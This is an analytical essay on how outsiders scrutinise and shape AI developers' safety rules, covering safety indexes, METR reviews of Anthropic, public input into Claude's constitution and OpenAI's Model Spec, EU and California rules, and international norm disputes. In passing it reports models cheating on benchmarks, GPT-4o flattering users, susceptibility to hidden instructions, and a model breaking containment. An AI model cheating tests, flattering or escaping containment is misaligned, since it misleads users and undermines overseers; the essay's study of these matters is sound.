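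Such grades can miss a lot. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The experts had given their grades before the disclosure, so they could not have taken the lapse into account. If they count it against Anthropic next time, a company that hid a similar lapse would get a better grade.

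Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read, so a company's rank depends heavily on the test and the model. Such tests also don't measure whether a company would delay a dangerous release.

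### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examines whether a company's evidence supports its own conclusion. Anthropic's scaling policy provides for regular reports on the risks its models pose. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement offers little reassurance about more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not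 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, and their conclusions stayed the same. Still, reviewers who know that a company can block publication may be more cautious.

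METR had much better access for a second investigation, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted a lot this time, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, though he agreed with many of the findings. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

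METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its work, though they give it free access to their models. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that its funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's report is some evidence against the idea that it writes favourable reviews on request.

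A more certain weakness is that this kind of scrutiny depends on developers inviting it, so a developer with poor practices can avoid it by not volunteering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The same four companies, counting Google DeepMind as Google, lead the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

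### Accusations of a broken framework

Anthropic's scaling policy sets an early warning threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading, the threshold had been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

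Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not be confident of this after METR's findings. METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so the evidence fits either reading. McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up to the policy.

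A company whose model crosses a threshold breaks its policy only if it then fails to do what the policy requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this in February 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

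OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that it had no evidence this one could. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. Both sides accepted the framework but disagreed about how to apply it. OpenAI had written the ambiguous rule and was also the first to interpret it, and an unclear rule gives a developer a defence that a precise one would not.

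### Audits by ordinary users

Users can test a product they already have, without the documents or access that professional reviewers need. User audits usually begin when somebody notices an odd result and posts it. Others try variations to find the cause, and together the posts become a public record of the fault.

In September 2020 Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. They made tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, then swapped them. The preview showed McConnell each time. Twitter had tested the system before launch without finding such bias. It ran a larger study, found a small preference for white people and a bigger one for women, and in 2021 stopped cropping most photos on its mobile apps.

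In April 2025, users posted examples of GPT-4o praising terrible ideas after an update, although flattery was already against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before launch, and said it would in future treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

Screenshots are weaker evidence than a controlled test, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and a user may have told it to behave strangely. Users also cannot see faults like Anthropic's missing filters. Companies could help by giving users somewhere to report what they find, but this was one of the weakest areas in the White House study. Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outside reports, and eight scored zero. Researchers who probe a system may also fear legal action.

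### What companies do after a bad grade

The evidence that scoring changes what companies disclose is better than the evidence that it changes their safety rules. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Answering the survey counts towards the grade, so the index may well have encouraged them to take part. Five companies answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

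The July index urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group and to make its thresholds measurable. The next month OpenAI announced a stricter Preparedness Framework, but it cited the Hugging Face breach and the capabilities of Astra as its reasons. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ as it published a more detailed framework. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and they are at least as likely as the earlier D to have prompted the new framework.

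METR's reviews are more closely connected to revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, the second dated three weeks after the first, and expected the company to update the public text to match. In May, METR (2026) judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and again expected changes to the public version. Such changes may improve the argument for a conclusion without making any rule stricter.

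Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its scaling policy since February. The change came after METR's criticism, but that does not show that the criticism caused it. The change also makes the February and August reports harder to compare, because Anthropic measured its models against a different threshold in each.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it. The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. A scorer who counted only broken promises would not penalize a company for withdrawing a promise. The index partly avoids this problem because its experts judge the frameworks themselves, and one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade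 for safety frameworks, a B-. Its document was the most detailed, and detail can make up for a missing commitment when experts give a single grade.

The institute told Anthropic to restore the commitment, but Anthropic has not done so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the whole arrangement rests on trust because the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

Scores may have more influence through the people who use them. The White House study cites research on an older scorecard that has graded technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. That research, based on interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy facts. The AI Safety Index has begun to serve the same purpose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)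 led with the weakened commitments, and four months later the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments.

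## Rules written with or by outsiders

Outsiders use scorecards and reviews to judge developers by existing rules, but they have also helped write some of the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, then decided what to do with the answers. Other rules have come from bargaining or legislation, and someone other than the company can usually enforce them.

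### A constitution put to the vote

In 2023 Anthropic was training Claude on a list of plain-English principles that it called a constitution. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes Claude more likely to give that kind of answer. Changing the list should change how Claude answers, and people who can't program can write principles for it.

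Anthropic had compiled its list of rules from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues tested whether members of the public could write one instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI.

The sample consisted of 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. It also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The filter improved the answers but left out people whom a chatbot might affect even if they had never taken an interest in one.

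Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding any. Together they cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.

The researchers cut the list to 275 proposals by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything outside the scope of the exercise. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. That was a fair technical reason, but such exclusions meant that participants could shape only what the chatbot wrote, not the system around it.

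To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = P(A) × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the estimated probabilities that a random member of group A and of group B, respectively, agrees with the statement. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.765. If 99% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is about 0.40, even though almost four-fifths of all participants agree.

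The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
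| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 (± 9.1) | 8.0 (± 9.2) |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its rules more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. When raters compared the models for harm, the public model scored 0 and the standard model 22, a barely significant difference. The score appears as "harmfulness" in the paper's table but as "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

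The experiment showed that ordinary people can write principles good enough to train a model on, and that doing so did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. It is weaker evidence that the model obeyed the principles, since Huang and colleagues had no direct test of how closely a model follows its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and much of the disagreement about safety concerns those conflicts.

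*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* objects that the process lets the majority's principles govern users who disagreed. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, because a large dissenting group can block a statement, but it does little to protect a minority too small or scattered to form a group. If 5% of participants reject a statement that everybody else supports, it will still pass easily.

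The method also favors vague statements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI? (2026)* found that people who appeared to agree that a chatbot should be truthful defined truthfulness in varying and conflicting ways, so a more exact statement would probably have lost votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, called the experiment a success and hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic did so on a small scale when it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, adding one principle from the research, which encourages respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

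In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasoning to Claude. Its main author was Amanda Askell, the company's in-house philosopher, according to VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". The reviewers may well have given better advice on an 84-page philosophical text than a random sample could have, but users did not choose them as representatives.

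### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI used a pilot with about 1,000 people to inform some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that August, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

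OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 invented chatbot requests on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good reply, but they did not review the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

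People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is a rough measure of support for the Spec, because it depends on one model's interpretation of a loosely worded text. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had earlier trained that model on human preference data, which probably influenced the interpretation.

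OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred that people wanted the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But having a researcher read every response would not work with many more participants.

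The proposals then went to internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results:

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
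| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

The participants wanted looser limits on political tailoring and erotica than OpenAI did. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for hesitating. It pointed out that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could favour erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

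*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, made the participants' reasoning easier to examine by publishing about 15,000 criteria attached to 986 requests. Many of the criteria conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context.

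To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, rank new answers. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking more often, ordering about three in four pairs correctly.

The researchers also published a shorter version of the data with up to four compatible criteria per request, which they said often reflects the dominant views among participants. They labelled all the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Anyone can use the criteria to measure how far a chatbot departs from what these people wanted, but nothing obliges OpenAI to make its chatbots meet them.

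### Who sets the agenda

Before OpenAI ran its survey, Cohen and Suzor, two legal scholars at Queensland University of Technology, had criticised this arrangement in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024). They argued that a company that runs a consultation decides who takes part, what participants may discuss and whether their recommendations are feasible. They cited an interview study in which people working in AI said that commercial laboratories usually ask for quick comments on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in deciding what to build.

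In its experiment, Anthropic chose the platform, removed statements and set the length of the constitution. In OpenAI's, the company chose the requests and wrote the answers that people ranked, and its staff decided which proposals to accept. Neither company asked participants whether it should release its next model, or who should check that the model was safe. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, which a survey about the wording of a chatbot's answers would not have shown.

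Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge a company's decisions from outside, and they name three conditions for this. They do not think better surveys would solve the problem.

People must be able to organise, because groups can share money and expertise and turn scattered complaints into a demand. Most appeal procedures, however, handle one person at a time. OpenAI's participants worked alone, and Anthropic's could vote on one another's statements but could not form a group and negotiate. Cohen and Suzor suggest giving public-interest groups a formal right to negotiate rules with companies, and letting people pool their data in cooperatives that bargain with AI developers over its use. Without such a route, people can draft detailed proposals that nobody has to read, as Chinese users of AI companions did.

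Cohen and Suzor argue that power must also be separated. They discuss the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. The board could remove him without persuading anybody, and it failed to give clear reasons. Cohen and Suzor would prefer many partly independent bodies that check one another, such as internal auditors with legal duties, professional associations and government buyers.

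These checkers need protection from being fired or ignored. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together in 2022 after the company did not consult them on plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

A newer example comes from developers. Austin writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new authority has no public overseer. The companies might still check one another to some extent, since each has an interest in exposing a rival's lapses, but they also share an interest in keeping compliance affordable.

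The remaining condition is independent information, because people cannot challenge what they do not know about. Cohen and Suzor recommend published audits, public incident databases and something like freedom-of-information requests to companies. The experiments did rather well on this point, because both companies released the data they had collected, which lets outsiders dispute the interpretation.

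The three conditions work best together. Cohen and Suzor's example is "robodebt", an Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people on benefits. Exposing it took a combination of complaints to the responsible department, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, and several official inquiries, so no single channel had to succeed on its own.

Better channels for challenging safety norms can also help people who are already powerful. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies listen most to groups that bring in revenue. The Pentagon would have satisfied all three of their conditions when it asked Anthropic to drop its limits.

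### The case for company-run consultation

Surveys that sample people by age, income and region include people who would never sue or post online. Lawsuits require an injury and a lawyer, and hashtags attract people who feel strongly. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that AI tools can now make such surveys more representative and more subtle. Rose works for IBM, which has a commercial interest in public acceptance of AI, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

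A company can also act on the answers quickly. Anthropic turned public statements into training instructions without waiting for a legislature, and parliaments are unlikely to vote on details such as how a chatbot should discuss the moon landing. Developers also know what a model can do, which helps them recognize when a popular proposal would not work.

The company's right to refuse is the feature critics like least, but it can protect people outside the sample. Participants wanted a chatbot that would write more tailored political messages, and the millions of people who might receive them had no chance to object. OpenAI was probably right to refuse, and it publicly explained the risk. But the same power lets a company overrule the public for bad reasons, and participants have nobody to appeal to.

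Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that fair procedures do not explain why a company should hold the power to make rules in the first place. A company can write clear rules, give reasons and hear appeals, as Meta does through its Oversight Board, and its decisions may become fairer as a result. Abiri would still move important rules into institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them.

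Some reformers want to keep the random sample but take the decision away from the company. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would select three model constitutions from those submitted by laboratories, researchers and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the choice but would then lose federal contracts that required one of the three.

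Under this plan, the federal government would enforce the council's choice through its purchasing. But in 2026 one of its largest departments used its purchasing power to demand fewer limits on AI, so the council's choice would need protection from the government that enforces it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, instead calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity as a whole and is independent of laboratories and national governments. This would avoid the conflict of interest, but the assembly could not enforce its decisions by withholding contracts.

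### The EU's code of practice

Nobody has yet built either body, but outsiders have helped negotiate rules with some legal force. The largest of these negotiations produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make these models, and the code explains how to comply.

Independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts. Model makers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies better access. Cohen and Suzor had already warned in 2024 that industry's long dominance and a preference for technical solutions would limit civil society's influence on European standards.

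In the dispute over which risks companies must assess, outside critics recovered part of what they had lost. In April 2025 Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft no longer required companies to assess certain risks to democracy and fundamental rights, only to consider doing so. The final text tells companies to take such risks into account when they look for large-scale dangers. But it names only four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

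Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance by other means. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for these models. Since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

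### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Its successor, SB 53, drew on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Legislators decided the text, campaign groups including Encode sponsored it, and AI companies lobbied over it. Anyone could follow the amendments as they appeared, unlike changes made in a company's internal review.

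Before the final vote, legislators removed an important clause that the campaigners wanted, which would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030. The law does require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law leaves much of a safety framework's content to the developer, who may change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer therefore risks a penalty if it breaks a commitment, but can still withdraw one fairly easily, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

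### The nurses' contracts

New York nurses won AI safeguards by striking in early 2026. Their union bargained with the hospitals, which decide what software to use on the wards, rather than with a model developer. Union members could vote against a deal they disliked.

A union contract of this kind normally lets a nurse file a grievance if she or he thinks the hospital has broken it. If the two sides do not agree, an outside arbitrator can decide the grievance. The nurse does not have to persuade a state official to take an interest. When the contract expires, the union can raise the subject again.

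Other unions have also used their power to refuse. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 99% of members of Equity, the British actors' union, voted to refuse digital scanning on set because they feared that AI would use the scans. Scattered chatbot users would find this hard to copy. An employer cannot easily replace thousands of nurses or actors at once, but a large AI company can lose thousands of subscribers with little effect. The nurses' contracts also bind only the hospitals that signed them, so a model's developer can change the product without consulting the union. Patients had no part in the negotiations.

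### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, someone leaked to the press a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing only to a small number of congressional offices. The leak allowed critics to respond to the draft, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then answered them publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Cimino's reply on his blog, thezvi, along with his own objections to it.

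The clearest change was to the clause on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Cimino said that Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. But the company promised to reword the clause so that states would clearly keep a role in two more areas, standards for independent evaluators and rules about whether a laboratory can shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was better than nothing but still unacceptable, because he considered the federal standard offered in exchange too weak.

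They disagreed more sharply about stopping a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this with urgent action against workplace hazards and argued that such a large power needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had recent reason to worry about abuse, since a court had just found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

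Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also worried that the government would have to rely on evidence from an evaluator chosen by the developer. Cimino acknowledged the risk of "evaluator shopping" and said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent it.

The draft also reused a limit that campaigners had accepted as a compromise in California. Cimino said its risk threshold came directly from existing Californian law, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would fall far below that threshold. A separate clause seems to cover such a case, since it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

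Mowshowitz judged the draft weaker overall than FRONTIER, a bill already before Congress, but welcomed a provision that would let a court stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model internally.

### Who decides, and what follows a breach

| Text | Who decides the wording | Who is bound | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP's researchers, from public votes | Nobody; it trained an experimental model | Nothing |
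| Model Spec after public input | OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own choice | OpenAI corrects the model or the text |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the others too | The AI Office can seek fines under the Act |
| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Large frontier developers | The attorney general can seek penalties |
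| Nurses' contracts | The union and the hospitals jointly | The hospitals that signed | Grievance, then usually arbitration |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, if it takes the bill up | Frontier developers, if it passes | The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model |

Consultation covers details that laws seldom address, such as whether a chatbot should answer a political question. The laws and the EU code deal more with what a company must assess, publish or report than with the content of conversations. A developer would probably resist letting a thousand members of the public decide when it may release a model, and legislators would struggle to write good rules about tone. The two routes therefore mostly govern different decisions, so people who have influence through one can still be shut out of decisions made through the other.

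Affected people rarely take part directly, whether companies or legislators write the rules. Companies pick experts or samples of people, and legislators hear from organisations that claim to speak for others. The nurses come closest to what Wiener means by access, because they chose their own negotiators and can renegotiate regularly.

The routes differ most in what happens when a company and its critics disagree about a rule. OpenAI treats a mismatch between a model and the Model Spec as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either one. This is sensible engineering, but it lets the company settle any dispute in its own favour. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 had taken effect a month earlier, so California's attorney general could take that question to court, where OpenAI's reading would be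 only one side's argument.

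## What other global norm disputes suggest about AI

Most disputes over AI developers' rules are too recent to show whether a norm can withstand prolonged challenges. Older international disputes have lasted decades, and some have known outcomes. The broadest comparison, *International Norm Disputes* (2023) by Lisbeth Zimmermann, Nicole Deitelhoff and three colleagues, examines six norms to find out when challenges weaken them.

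### Six norms under attack

| Case | What the norm required or allowed | Main challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Torture ban | Nobody may torture, even in an emergency | United States after 2001 |
| Responsibility to Protect | States must protect their people from atrocities, and other states must act if they fail | Governments wary of intervention |
| International Criminal Court | States must prosecute the gravest crimes, or the court will | Sudan and Kenya, then the African Union |
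| Whaling moratorium | No commercial whaling | Japan, Norway, Iceland |
| Privateering | Governments could license private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels | European naval powers in the 1850s |
| Transatlantic slave trade | Traders could buy people in Africa and ship them to the Americas | Abolitionists, then the British government |

*Norm Disputes*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK), lists privateering and the slave trade as the project's examples of norms that eroded completely. Both norms permitted practices that almost everyone now condemns, so the weakening of a norm can be progress.

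Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise four indicators of a norm's robustness that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed in an earlier article. The indicators are whether states endorse the norm in treaties and speeches, whether others react to violations, whether most actors comply, and whether institutions have adopted the norm into their own rules. These indicators can conflict. Governments may praise a norm they break, or attack one they still mostly obey. This is partly why researchers studying the same norm can disagree about how strong it is.

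They also had to distinguish disputes over whether a norm applied to a case from disputes over whether the norm was valid. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff explain how this worked in two of the cases in *Contestation from within* (2024). A government that denies its interrogation methods amount to torture is disputing application, while one that claims an exception for emergencies is disputing validity, because the ban on torture allows no exceptions. The American legal memos of the early 2000s did both, presenting their challenge to the ban's validity as a dispute over its application.

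*International Norm Disputes* finds that norms are likely to weaken when challengers deny their core claims, but stay robust when challengers dispute only how they are applied, unless those disputes become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers turned against a norm itself when they saw the institutions in charge as unfair. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

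The International Criminal Court is a good example of the argument about fairness. African states had helped to found the court, and its first cases came from African governments that asked it to investigate crimes in their own countries. The dispute began when the prosecutor sought a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2008. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case, which the court's statute allows, but the Council only took note of the request. African states then proposed letting the UN General Assembly suspend cases if the Council did not act, but that proposal also failed.

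After this, the criticism spread and became more radical. The African Union told its members not to cooperate with the warrant, and Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment. Some governments called the court a colonial instrument for hunting Africans. The Union later urged its members to withdraw. Burundi left in 2017, while South Africa and The Gambia announced that they would leave but stayed.

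The dispute over torture had the opposite outcome. In 2006 an American delegation defended the government's interrogation methods before the UN Committee against Torture, which reviews all parties to the torture convention by the same procedure. The committee rejected the American arguments. The United States disputed the committee's authority but kept taking part in its reviews, and by 2008 the American challenge had almost disappeared. Few other governments had copied it.

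Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference partly to procedure, because the committee treated states as equals and the Security Council did not. They acknowledge that criticism from allies and doubts inside the American intelligence agencies also mattered. The possible consequences differed too, since Bashir faced arrest, while the committee could only send the United States recommendations. A challenger that faces only recommendations has less reason to walk out, whether or not the procedure is fair.

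### Whaling and the Responsibility to Protect

In 2013, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann contrasted the norm on whaling with the Responsibility to Protect. Both had provoked constant argument, and observers had predicted that both would decline.

Governments created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention to keep the whaling industry going. The commission set quotas too high, and whale stocks collapsed. In the 1970s environmental groups turned whaling into a moral issue and won over the United States, a former whaling country. They also encouraged developing countries that did not hunt whales to join the commission, which produced the three-quarters majority needed to pass a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. The United States threatened to restrict seafood imports from countries that kept whaling, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped.

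At first, people argued mainly about the whaling moratorium's exemptions for science and for indigenous communities that depended on whales. The Makah, an indigenous people in the American state of Washington, asked for a licence although they had not hunted for 70 years. Industrial whalers had emptied their coastal waters of whales, so a rule that required continuous hunting penalised them for damage others had done. Japan worked hard to show that its scientific hunt complied with the commission's rules. Neither asked the commission to abandon the ban.

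That changed in the 1990s. Anti-whaling governments had justified the moratorium as a temporary measure while whale numbers were uncertain. When scientists concluded that some populations, including minke whales, were not endangered, these governments blocked or delayed proposals to relax the moratorium. Supporters of whaling could fairly say that they had met the original condition and their opponents had changed it. American threats of sanctions and activists' attacks on whaling ships further angered people in Japan, Norway and Iceland, where whaling was by then more a matter of principle than money.

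Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling also joined the opposition, arguing that Western countries had no right to decide what others ate. Japan recruited new members to the commission, as environmentalists had done. In 2006 the pro-whaling side narrowly passed a declaration against the ban but lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. Bailey (2008) adds two earlier weaknesses: the norm had proved unexpectedly ambiguous, and no community of experts had formed to support it.

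In 2013 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann noted that nobody had the job of settling such disputes. The International Court of Justice did settle one the following year, ruling that Japan's Antarctic whaling was not genuinely for science. Japan redesigned the programme and carried on, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its departure damaged the ban on commercial whaling as a shared rule, but it also ended the Antarctic hunt, one of those that environmentalists most disliked.

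The Responsibility to Protect grew out of the failure to stop mass killings in the 1990s. At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so, and act through the Security Council if it manifestly fails. An expert commission had proposed more in 2001, including restraint in the use of vetoes and criteria for using force, but governments left these out.

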